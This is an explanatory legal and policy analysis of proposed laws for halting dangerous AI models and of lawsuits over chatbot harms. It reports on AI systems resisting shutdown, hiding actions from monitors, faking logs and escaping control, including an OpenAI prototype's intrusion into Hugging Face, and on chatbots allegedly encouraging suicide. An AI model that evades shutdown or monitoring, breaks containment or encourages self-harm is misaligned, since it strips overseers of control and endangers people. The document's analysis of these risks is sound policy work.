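3. The head of the agency makes a detailed determination that the risk exists and that no alternative to a restriction would prevent the catastrophe.
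4. The department asks a judge of the federal District Court for the District of Columbia to suspend the model. It can't order a suspension itself.
5. The judge decides without deferring to the department's view, and must consider the harm that a restriction would do to the developer and to others.

An imminent enumerated risk is a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. California law uses the same thresholds, but its list of causes also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and several crimes.

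A judge can act before anyone has died. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can guide a novice through making a contagious virus, and the developer's records show that a violent group is using the model for this. A judge could suspend the model because the attack could kill far more than 50 people and may happen soon. Now suppose 60 people have already died in a cyberattack that exploited one weakness in a model, and the developer has since fixed that weakness. The past deaths alone would not justify a suspension, because the risk that caused them is gone.

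*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, observed that no incident disclosed by the leading developers had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The draft would still allow a halt, because the judge would have to consider what the model could foreseeably do next.

A court could halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its release. This would matter for a system like the internal OpenAI prototype in the Hugging Face intrusion.

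### Whether the number is too high

Supporters of AI regulation reacted to the draft with hostility. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of the reactions in his newsletter, thezvi. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan called the draft "astonishingly bad". Calvin thought passing it would reduce people's protection against catastrophes. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it "pretty reasonable" and gave Anthropic credit for proposing more than other developers had, but considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July.

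Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to criticisms about the draft's effect on state law, the difficulty of blocking a model, the size of the risk threshold and whether the company had learned enough from the summer's incidents. On the threshold, he said Anthropic had copied California's standard, that the number did not limit companies' liability or the government's other powers, and that it was probably time to re-evaluate it.

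Mowshowitz answered that the numbers had always been a political compromise and that the Hugging Face intrusion had shown how they work in practice. Without 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, he wrote, the intrusion "would not trigger anything". This is wrong about the draft, because a halt would depend on foreseeable harm and, according to Cimino, a developer would have to report any model that broke containment and gained access to outside systems.

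The threshold excludes some serious dangers, such as a model that could help with many attacks on medical devices, each of which could hurt at most 20 people. Lowering it to ten would let a judge suspend that model, but would hardly matter for a model that could help start a pandemic. Most of the critics' worst cases are disasters on that scale, and for those the threshold is the least important of the draft's conditions.

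### Imminence

Calvin objected more strongly to the rest of the test, which he called an "absurdly high bar". Its first problem is that it requires imminence, and a model may be dangerous long before any attack is imminent. SB 1047's fines have the same problem, but it is worse here because a halt is meant to prevent the attack. If the government must wait until a terrorist is about to use the model, it can act only if it knows about the terrorist.

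Waiting can also make a halt useless. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall stolen copies. A court order would do the most good while the weights were still secure, but a judge might then find that no disaster was close.

There is a reasonable case for the condition. The power to shut down a product overnight is normally reserved for emergencies, and without a test of how soon the harm would occur, the Commerce Department could petition against any model whose long-term effects worried it. But a legislature could deal with this by keeping the fast procedure in Anthropic's draft, which covers only imminent harm, and adding a slower one, with a full hearing, for models that are dangerous but not about to cause a disaster.

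### The burden of proof

Even if the risk were imminent, the Commerce Department would also have to show that nothing short of a restriction would work, and the judge would give no special weight to its expertise. Calvin also objected that the judge must consider the harm a restriction would cause but is not told to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the department has to prove the danger to get an order, so a judge could hardly ignore it. An express list of reasons against an order could still change the outcome of a close case.

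The standard matters most for disasters that are unlikely but enormous. Suppose that suspending a model for three weeks would cost its developer and customers $500 million. If the model stays in use, there is a 1% chance that someone will use it during those weeks for a cyberattack that does $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, twice the cost of the suspension. The draft could allow an order here, since it requires only a risk of disaster. But a judge who wanted evidence that the attack would probably happen would refuse.

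Cimino compared the procedure to the urgent court action available against workplace and chemical dangers. He said judges should apply "a meaningful standard", though not one so high that the government could never use the power. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, while some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He pointed out that in a workplace emergency the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. In his view, the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

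The evidence would come largely from an evaluator that the company had chosen and was paying. Bullock considered the lack of government licensing a serious flaw, because evaluators could compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome reviews. An evaluator that wanted repeat business would have a reason not to report an imminent risk. Cimino said Anthropic was still looking for ways to prevent "evaluator shopping". Bullock did praise the scheme for having evaluators work continuously and for giving them better access to information than they would have under the FRONTIER Act.

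### Who may act

Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask for a suspension. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* says the draft would forbid the rest of the federal government from acting on its own to stop a company developing a model, releasing it or using it internally. But Cimino said the procedure would not replace the government's "other national security authorities or export controls". These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the ban has exceptions. Such exceptions would let the government repeat the June suspension, which the draft would otherwise have made unlawful.

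Calvin read another provision as preventing states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model, even to protect their residents from imminent catastrophe. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said the draft would make it harder for a court to restrict a dangerous AI. Eight states suing OpenAI have already asked a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards, according to Mowshowitz. The states are relying on courts' existing powers and do not need to predict more than 50 casualties. Cimino promised to clarify the states' role, including in regulating a company's capacity to shut down a model.

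Bullock, who thought the FRONTIER Act better overall, gave the best defence of the draft's restrictions. He noted that emergency shutdown powers are among the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes. Anthropic has some reason to worry about this, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and restricted its models in June. The journalist Kelsey Piper was less generous about the same motive, concluding that Anthropic, while admitting that its work is extremely dangerous, was terrified of an executive branch that could make it stop at short notice.

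The risk of abuse is a stronger argument for review by an independent judge and a duty to give written reasons than for the rest of the draft's test. A judge who examined an order within a few days could stop an official who was punishing a company, even if the government didn't have to prove that every alternative would fail. The harm threshold also gives some protection, since an official would have to explain how the model could cause such a large disaster. However, an official acting in bad faith could easily describe a cyberattack that did $1 billion in damage, but would find it much harder to produce evidence for it.

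### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model. A judge would normally review the order only after it took effect.

The bill uses California's definition of catastrophic risk with small changes. It keeps the harm count and the single-incident rule but adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons. A model that helps a criminal build a cyber weapon could therefore qualify even if the criminal directs every step. California's definition probably excludes that case.

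To issue an order, the Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk only has to be a foreseeable and material risk of harm. Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, though the disaster can be years away. A model that can already help make a pandemic virus presents such a risk, even if nobody is known to be planning an attack. A court might read "imminent" more strictly, but the definition makes the FRONTIER Act's timing test look much easier to meet than the one in Anthropic's draft.

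The process begins with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination by the Secretary. The developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. After that, the deadlines work as follows:

- The developer has 10 days from receiving the order to ask for a hearing inside the department.
- The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request, and has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
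- The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest, or 7 days after the Secretary's decision on the hearing if that comes first.
- Before it lapses, the Secretary can replace it with a final order that has written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on new findings.

If a developer receives an order on March 1 and requests a hearing on March 11, the Secretary has until April 10 to decide. The provisional order ends on April 15 unless a final one has replaced it.

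A developer can challenge a final order in the federal District Court for the District of Columbia, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The court can set the order aside only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. This test gives the Secretary considerable discretion, whereas Anthropic's draft would have the court decide the matter afresh.

Courts can't conduct ordinary review of a provisional order until a final order follows. A Secretary could therefore suspend a model for up to 45 days, let the order lapse, and never have to defend the evidence to a judge, although the developer could still raise constitutional claims. The June suspension lasted less than three weeks, so it would fit within that period. The bill limits this risk somewhat by requiring the Secretary to notify Congress within three days and barring a repeat provisional order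 without materially different facts. A short court review during the first week would protect developers better and would hardly slow the government, since the model would already be offline.

The Secretary can order restrictions on certain users, purposes or means of access instead of switching off a whole model. For example, the department could stop a model from doing unsupervised work on hospital networks while allowing its other uses. An order would also cover modified versions of the model, and later models trained largely on its outputs. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could face ten years in prison.

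Like Anthropic's draft, the bill relies on outside evaluators, but the government would license them. They would examine only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk and inadequate safeguards would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act without a referral, including against smaller frontier developers.

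The bill would let the government see a lot but act only on large risks. The commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* makes the first point too, but it says the government could act only on large events. An order doesn't require an event. Theft of model weights and loss of control would be reportable even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face intrusion would probably have qualified. After an intrusion like that one, the department could demand an extra assessment of OpenAI's models. If the assessment showed that similar agents could foreseeably do more than $1 billion in damage in one attack, the Secretary could issue an order.

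The bill would also be the only authority under which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit may be weaker than it appears, because an administration that wanted to repeat the June suspension could say it was controlling exports for a different reason.

### Halting a model without a 50-person forecast

Some halt powers work without any prediction about 50 people. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, according to TechTarget. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down a system once a "covered incident" had occurred. Any one of these events would be enough:

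- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

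The second is a realised-harm trigger with a much lower harm count than California's. The other three are incident triggers and don't require any victims. An agent that faked its logs to avoid a shutdown could therefore be subject to an order before it had done any damage. The department would have to choose a response proportionate to the incident. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A request for reconsideration would not pause the order.

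The bill also has a gap, because the department could not use test results to order the shutdown of an obedient model that can help a novice make a virus but has caused no covered incident. The FRONTIER Act could apply to that model, but it might not apply to an agent that hid small actions from its developer, since those actions might not point to a disaster above the harm-count threshold.

The Kill Switch Act also excludes events in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face intrusion began in a test, so OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion applied. The stronger argument is that an attack on another company is no longer part of a test, but the text is ambiguous. The bill is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so its drafters probably did not have such a case in mind.

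Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing their own bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill*, which cited Punchbowl. The dispute was over whether the law should only require developers to disclose risks or also give the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. Without that power, the harm count would only determine what a company must disclose.

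The European Commission can already act to restrict AI models without predicting a number of casualties. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". If its own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level, it can also request measures to reduce that risk. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider and can make the provider's promises binding.

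The Commission can make a request under Article 93 without prior approval from a judge. The request has legal force because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores it. The test, whether a measure is "necessary and appropriate", is more flexible than the American ones and could cover harm to fundamental rights as well as deaths. It is also less predictable, because the phrase gives a company little idea of where the limit lies. The power to restrict or recall concerns models on the market, so as worded it doesn't fit a prototype that a company uses only internally.

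| Power | Who decides | Harm required | Main further condition | When a court can review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export controls | Commerce Department | None | Sharing with foreign nationals without a license | After the restriction |
| AEGIS draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, above the count | Harm is imminent and no alternative would work | Before a suspension |
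| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Foreseeable, above the count | The risk is present or impending | Normally after a final order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | None for three triggers; 10 deaths or $100 million in damage for the fourth | A covered incident has occurred | After the order |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | No fixed amount | The measure is necessary and appropriate | After the measure |

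### Amodei's proposal to link blocking to safeguards

Six weeks after Politico's report, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a different basis for stopping a model. Dario Amodei published the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on November 30, with five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out in detail:

- Developers would have to assess risks before they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
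- A government body or an approved third party would test and audit models. Officials could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk to society, following a clear procedure.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- A much more capable model would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before its developer could use it to improve the next generation. Officials could extend the wait.
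- Models that reached a given level of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security. If a model did not, officials could block its training or deployment.

The last principle is a capability trigger. Suppose a law required developers to protect the weights of any model that could break into a well-defended hospital network, with security strong enough to keep out criminal gangs. If tests showed that a model had this ability, and an inspection found that its weights were poorly protected, officials could stop its deployment that day. They wouldn't have to estimate how many patients an attack might kill, identify an attacker or show that harm was imminent. The developer could get the block lifted by improving its security.

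Rules based on a model's abilities and safeguards better match what the government can observe. Testers can measure an ability and inspect a safeguard, but nobody can reliably forecast whether a future attack will hurt 40 people or 60. The difficulty is in deciding beforehand which abilities matter and what protection each one requires. Harm counts could still guide that choice, as they do in developers' frameworks. The standards would also need frequent revision, and a weak standard would let a dangerous model through, as would a harm-count threshold set too high.

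Anthropic had supported blocking before the October draft. Its June framework, published with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for "regulatory authority with teeth." The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a plan under which an agency could block or withdraw models that posed unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators require aircraft to pass inspections before they fly. The plan also covered the use of AI to automate AI research, which is not among the three causes in Politico's account of the October draft. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York State Assembly, complained that the October draft was weaker than the June framework and in places weaker than state law.

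Cimino said the draft aims to block models with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. That aim is close to Amodei's last principle, but the draft as reported requires the government to prove an imminent risk of harm above the threshold. Cimino said the company had not yet turned some of Amodei's ideas about pacing into legislative language because they were too new.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Amodei describing his essay as "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation", so it is not a bill either. He hasn't specified the capability levels, the standards for each level or how a company could appeal. He also opposed a general stop or pause in AI development, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic voluntarily moved the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November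 to January 2027 and began testing a 14-day version of the waiting period.

Some AI safety experts told Common Dreams that the proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, argued for banning any AI too powerful for humans to control and pointed to his bill with Senator Bernie Sanders, which would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. Such a ban also depends on capability, but a developer could not avoid it by adding safeguards. Its effect on developers and officials would depend largely on how the law defined superintelligence, since no existing test shows when a model becomes uncontrollable.

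### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these federal bills appears to have become law by December 2026. On November 5, Baker Botts described Anthropic's proposal as an early, private draft, and no member of Congress appears to have introduced it since. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act were before the House, and there was no sign that either had passed. The two representatives behind the FRONTIER Act had earlier written a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful overall because of its effect on state laws. The Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had not been introduced, as far as public reports show.

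The November elections changed the prospects of all these bills. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Bills that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on January 3 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Mowshowitz warned in October that supporters of a weaker law might try to pass one between the election and that date. Bullock expected the next round of bills to be more ambitious than Anthropic's draft, particularly on evaluators who work inside the companies.

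## What remedies exist for harm below the count

Someone injured by an AI model can sue its developer under ordinary state law, however small the harm, and a state attorney general can sue as well. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois don't restrict these suits. But a 2026 Illinois bill would have ended most lawsuits over very large harms, and Anthropic's draft federal bill from the same year, the AEGIS Act, could stop state courts from ordering a company to suspend a model.

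### Harm that falls outside a catastrophic-risk law

Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit over a single death, brought by the parents of a woman who died in 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. SB 53 doesn't list medical advice among its routes to harm, so deaths from such advice would fall outside its definition of catastrophic risk even if there were 1,000 of them.

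Deaths can also accumulate one at a time. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about at least six deaths in which chatbots had allegedly played a part, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Even 600 such deaths would fall below the count under the single-incident rule, because each would be a separate incident.

Fraud is harder to classify. If thousands of scammers, each working alone, used a model to take $200 from each of 10 million people, the total would be $2 billion, but no single scheme would come near the $1 billion that California requires. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) pointed out that the AEGIS draft doesn't list fraud as a cause. The draft's threshold limits the power to block a model, but its testing and reporting duties would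 apply anyway, so the magazine went too far when it wrote that the government could not regulate a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people.

Victims of a larger disaster would be in much the same legal position, because none of the three state laws gives anyone a new right to sue. The documents the laws require could still help victims in an ordinary lawsuit. If a developer promised in its framework to test for a danger and then skipped the test, an injured person could use the broken promise as evidence of carelessness.

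### What an injured person has to prove

The private suits against OpenAI rely mainly on negligence and product liability. To prove negligence, a claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care and acted less carefully than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the injury. Under product liability, a claimant can win by showing that a defective design or a missing warning caused the harm. For design defects, California doesn't require proof that the company was careless.

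Courts have only partly settled whether a chatbot counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the death of a 14-year-old. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

Causation is the hardest part of most of these cases. In California, the company's conduct must have been a substantial factor in the harm, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. Conduct usually doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it. A family therefore usually has to persuade a jury that the harm would not have happened if the chatbot had ended a conversation or alerted someone.

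*Raine v. OpenAI* is the best-known example. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his plans and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and has argued that he had been at risk for years, that he got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be partly true, since a chatbot can increase the danger to someone already at risk. The jury would have to decide whether ChatGPT did so, and by enough to make OpenAI liable.

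Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled on April 13, 2026, that the state case was not a reason to dismiss the federal one. He reasoned that whether the chatbot encouraged violence towards others is a different question from whether it encouraged self-harm. He didn't decide whether ChatGPT caused either death. A harm count would add the two deaths together, but in court each estate has to prove causation separately.

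In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents families, announced more negligence suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old in Lebanon. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' account that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that nobody alerted them. They also say that police found no history of mental illness and identified his long philosophical conversations with AI as a contributing factor. That police finding would help the family prove causation, though OpenAI could dispute the reasoning behind it and a court would have to weigh the evidence itself.

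OpenAI faces dozens of private suits over suicide, violence and other harm. California courts have grouped many of them into one coordinated proceeding, number 5431 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Neither *Raine* nor the other suits described here appear to have reached a verdict by December 2026, so most of the important legal questions are still open.

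Victims of an attack by a third party would find it harder to recover damages from the developer. In the hypothetical hospital attack, 12 patients died after a criminal left an AI agent to extort money. Their families would have to show that the developer should have foreseen such a crime and that a reasonable safeguard would have prevented it. The developer would blame the criminal, and perhaps the hospital for poor security. Negligence law also often doesn't cover purely financial losses. Someone who lost $200 to a scammer would have little reason to hire a lawyer unless many victims could sue together.

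### The eight states' suits against OpenAI

An attorney general can bring a case that no single victim would find worthwhile. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate complaints against OpenAI in their own states' courts, though some accounts describe a joint suit. Bernard and Hendrix found that the complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. Florida had made similar claims in June, so courts in nine states may now rule on much the same allegations.

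The states mainly claim that OpenAI misled parents and the public by presenting ChatGPT as safe. Under consumer-protection law, a state generally has to prove that the company engaged in a deceptive or unfair practice, not that the practice caused a particular death. This avoids much of the difficulty in *Raine*, because an attorney general could win by showing that OpenAI knew of a serious danger to children while advertising the product as suitable for them, even if nobody could say exactly what led one child to harm himself. The states also claim that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

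A win for the states does less for the families. The states are seeking civil penalties, damages and changes to the product, but a penalty paid to a state doesn't compensate the people who were hurt. Those people would usually still need to file their own suits.

The request to stop testing advanced models matters most for catastrophic risk, but accounts differ on which states made it. Mowshowitz attributed it to all eight states suing OpenAI, while TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* names only Arkansas. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* says the remedies vary by state and cites Arkansas as an example of the states seeking a halt "until adequate safeguards are implemented". Arkansas also seeks limits on models that can improve themselves.

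A court could grant so broad an order only if it found a legal violation that justified it. If Arkansas proves only that OpenAI's advertising was misleading, the natural remedy is an order to advertise honestly. The nuisance claim is a better basis for restricting tests, if Arkansas can show that testing itself endangers the public. Iowa has gone further and made OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents a separate count in its complaint.

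Several of the complaints rely on the Hugging Face intrusion and other cases of agents acting without permission. One alleges that the public has suffered "irreparable harm", including cyberattacks and "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. The claim of irreparable harm matters because courts usually grant an injunction only when money could not repair the damage later. The intrusion is real evidence that a test can hurt outsiders, but much weaker evidence of a threat to civilization. A state judge may hesitate to rely on a forecast to control research that a company conducts in California.

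No court appears to have ruled on the request by December 2026. On December 4, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) still described the states' claims as allegations.

### How Illinois SB 3444 would have removed a remedy

In February 2026, Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which would have used a harm count to protect developers from lawsuits. The bill says that a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it meets certain conditions. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage to property rights. The model had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be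 a crime if a person did it.

To get the protection, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at release. A developer that met these conditions would have kept the protection even if it had been careless, and most negligence suits are about carelessness.

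Suppose a developer carelessly leaves out a safeguard, and its model then helps someone carry out a gas attack. If the attack seriously injures 99 people with claims worth $5 million each, the developer could owe $495 million. If the attack seriously injures 100 people, the developer would owe nothing as long as it had published the right documents and had not been reckless.

Several details made the conditions even easier to meet. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of the company's testing, thresholds and precautions, and the developer could redact it. The bill required the developer to follow the protocol before release but didn't cover the period after release. The publication conditions did not apply if the developer didn't reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify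 by accepting the EU's safety and security requirements or by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models.

SB 3444 did not require the victims to be part of a single incident, which could have widened developers' immunity. Suppose criminals attack nine hospitals separately and 12 patients die at each. After the ninth attack, the developer could argue that its model had caused 108 deaths and that it was now immune from suits over all of them, including the first 12. A court might reject this argument. Adding up incidents makes a law less protective of the public when the total gives the developer immunity, although it has the opposite effect when the total creates a duty for the developer.

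The bill's immunity would have started at a level of harm that a large developer can afford to pay for, where the prospect of a lawsuit still gives it good reason to be careful. A supporter could still defend the bill as a trade in which developers publish their safety plans and get some certainty in return. Claims from one disaster could otherwise bankrupt a company that had done most things right.

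OpenAI backed SB 3444. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes WIRED as reporting that this seemed to mark a change of strategy for the company, which had until then mostly opposed liability bills. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass and that its approach to corporate liability was weak. A rival bill, SB 3261, used a threshold of 50 people for catastrophes, but would also have made developers liable for causing the death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress of even one child.

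SB 3444 never got out of committee. Senators extended its deadline several times and then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) record. It does not appear to have moved since. SB 315, the frontier law Illinois enacted in July, contains no such immunity.

### What the AEGIS draft would take from the states

Anthropic's federal draft doesn't give developers immunity. Its effect on remedies comes from its preemption clause, which would displace parts of state law.

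| State power | Effect of the draft, as commentators and Anthropic describe it |
|---|---|
| Rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Displaced, at least in part |
| Laws and court orders that suspend a model | Displaced, on Calvin's reading |
| Common-law liability, such as negligence | Kept, according to Cimino |
| Child-protection and whistleblower laws | Kept, according to Cimino |

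The first row, from Baker Botts, covers the Illinois audits and most of what California's SB 53 requires. Anthropic said in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", according to CNA. The draft would not count as a strong federal law if it is weaker in places than state law, as Bores complained.

Calvin was more worried about the courts. In comments collected by thezvi, he said the draft would remove state courts' general powers to restrain defendants and protect the public. If he is right, Arkansas could no longer get an order halting OpenAI's tests, even though its case relies on ordinary state law. Only the federal government could seek such an order, and it would need to show an imminent risk of harm above the count. State courts can now, at least in principle, restrain a company whose model endangers ten people. Under Calvin's reading, they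 could not suspend that model, and the federal procedure would not cover it either.

In a reply reprinted by thezvi, Cimino said for Anthropic that the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability" and resolves ambiguous wording in the states' favour. He and Calvin could both be right, because Cimino was describing lawsuits for damages, while Calvin was describing orders that stop a company from doing something. If so, a family could sue after a death, but a state couldn't get a model suspended to prevent another. The rule on ambiguity would not help the state if the draft expressly bars orders suspending a model, as Calvin says it does.

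Consumer-protection suits are in a less certain position because they rest on statutes, not common law, and Cimino did not list them among the powers states would keep. The rule on ambiguity might save them. Another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, is clearer. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reads that draft's preemption clause as leaving both consumer-protection and common-law claims in place.

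Cimino compared the clause to federal law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. The Supreme Court has ruled differently on injured people's state-law claims in those two fields. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), it allowed a state-law award of punitive damages against a nuclear company despite federal safety regulation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that federal approval of a medical device blocked a patient's state-law claims about its safety. If Anthropic wants to preserve liability, Congress would have to say so clearly in the text.

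Congress could also expand liability. Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March, would let people sue developers for negligence and defective products over physical, financial, reputational or psychological harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). In principle, that could help the person who lost $200 to a scammer.

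### Weil's proposal for small cases that reveal a larger danger

Ordinary damages cover only the harm that happened. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that this is too little when the same conduct also risked a disaster. If the disaster happens, the developer may be unable to pay, or there may be no working court. He proposed that courts add punitive damages (money beyond compensation) in smaller cases, so that the developer pays in advance for the risk it took.

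Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets releases an agent without a safeguard that would have cost $600 million. The developer can expect 20 small incidents, each causing $10 million of harm that it will have to pay for. There is also a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion in damage.

- The small incidents cost society $200 million, and the expected cost of the disaster is $1 billion, so the total is $1.2 billion.
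- The company expects to pay the $200 million, but only $50 million for the disaster (one-thousandth of its assets), for a total of $250 million.

The safeguard would benefit society by more than it costs, but the company would lose money by buying it. The company expects to pay $950 million less than the harm it risks causing. Spreading that shortfall over the 20 small cases adds $47.5 million in punitive damages to the $10 million in compensation in each case. With these damages, the company expects to pay $1.2 billion, so it buys the safeguard.

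Weil would concentrate punitive damages on cases where the precaution that could have prevented the small harm would also have reduced the risk of a much larger one. An AI agent's attack on one hospital fits this description, because better limits on hacking could also prevent an attack on a hundred. The chatbot suicide cases mostly don't, because a safeguard that recognises a user in distress would hardly affect the chance of an engineered pandemic. The proposal would therefore do little for most of the families now suing OpenAI.

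The calculation also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. The table changes only the chance of the disaster.

| Chance of the disaster | Expected harm from it | Punitive damages per small case | Multiple of the $10 million compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $4.75 million | 0.475 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $47.5 million | 4.75 |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $475 million | 47.5 |

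Reasonable experts could defend any of these rows, though the last award is 100 times the first. A jury would choose among them after hearing about one injury. Weil's supporters could answer that a rough estimate is better than treating the risk as zero, as ordinary damages mostly do. Developers' own risk assessments would be useful evidence, but companies would then have a reason to write less down.

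Insurance is another problem. Weil wanted to require developers to carry it, so that money would be available for victims and insurers would have a reason to demand safer models. But California doesn't allow insurance to cover punitive damages, because they are meant to make the wrongdoer pay. A company worth $50 billion could probably absorb the $950 million itself. A small developer could go bankrupt after the first few awards, and later victims might not even receive compensation. Allowing insurance to cover punitive damages would fix that, but to set a price, the insurer would need its own estimate of the chance of disaster.

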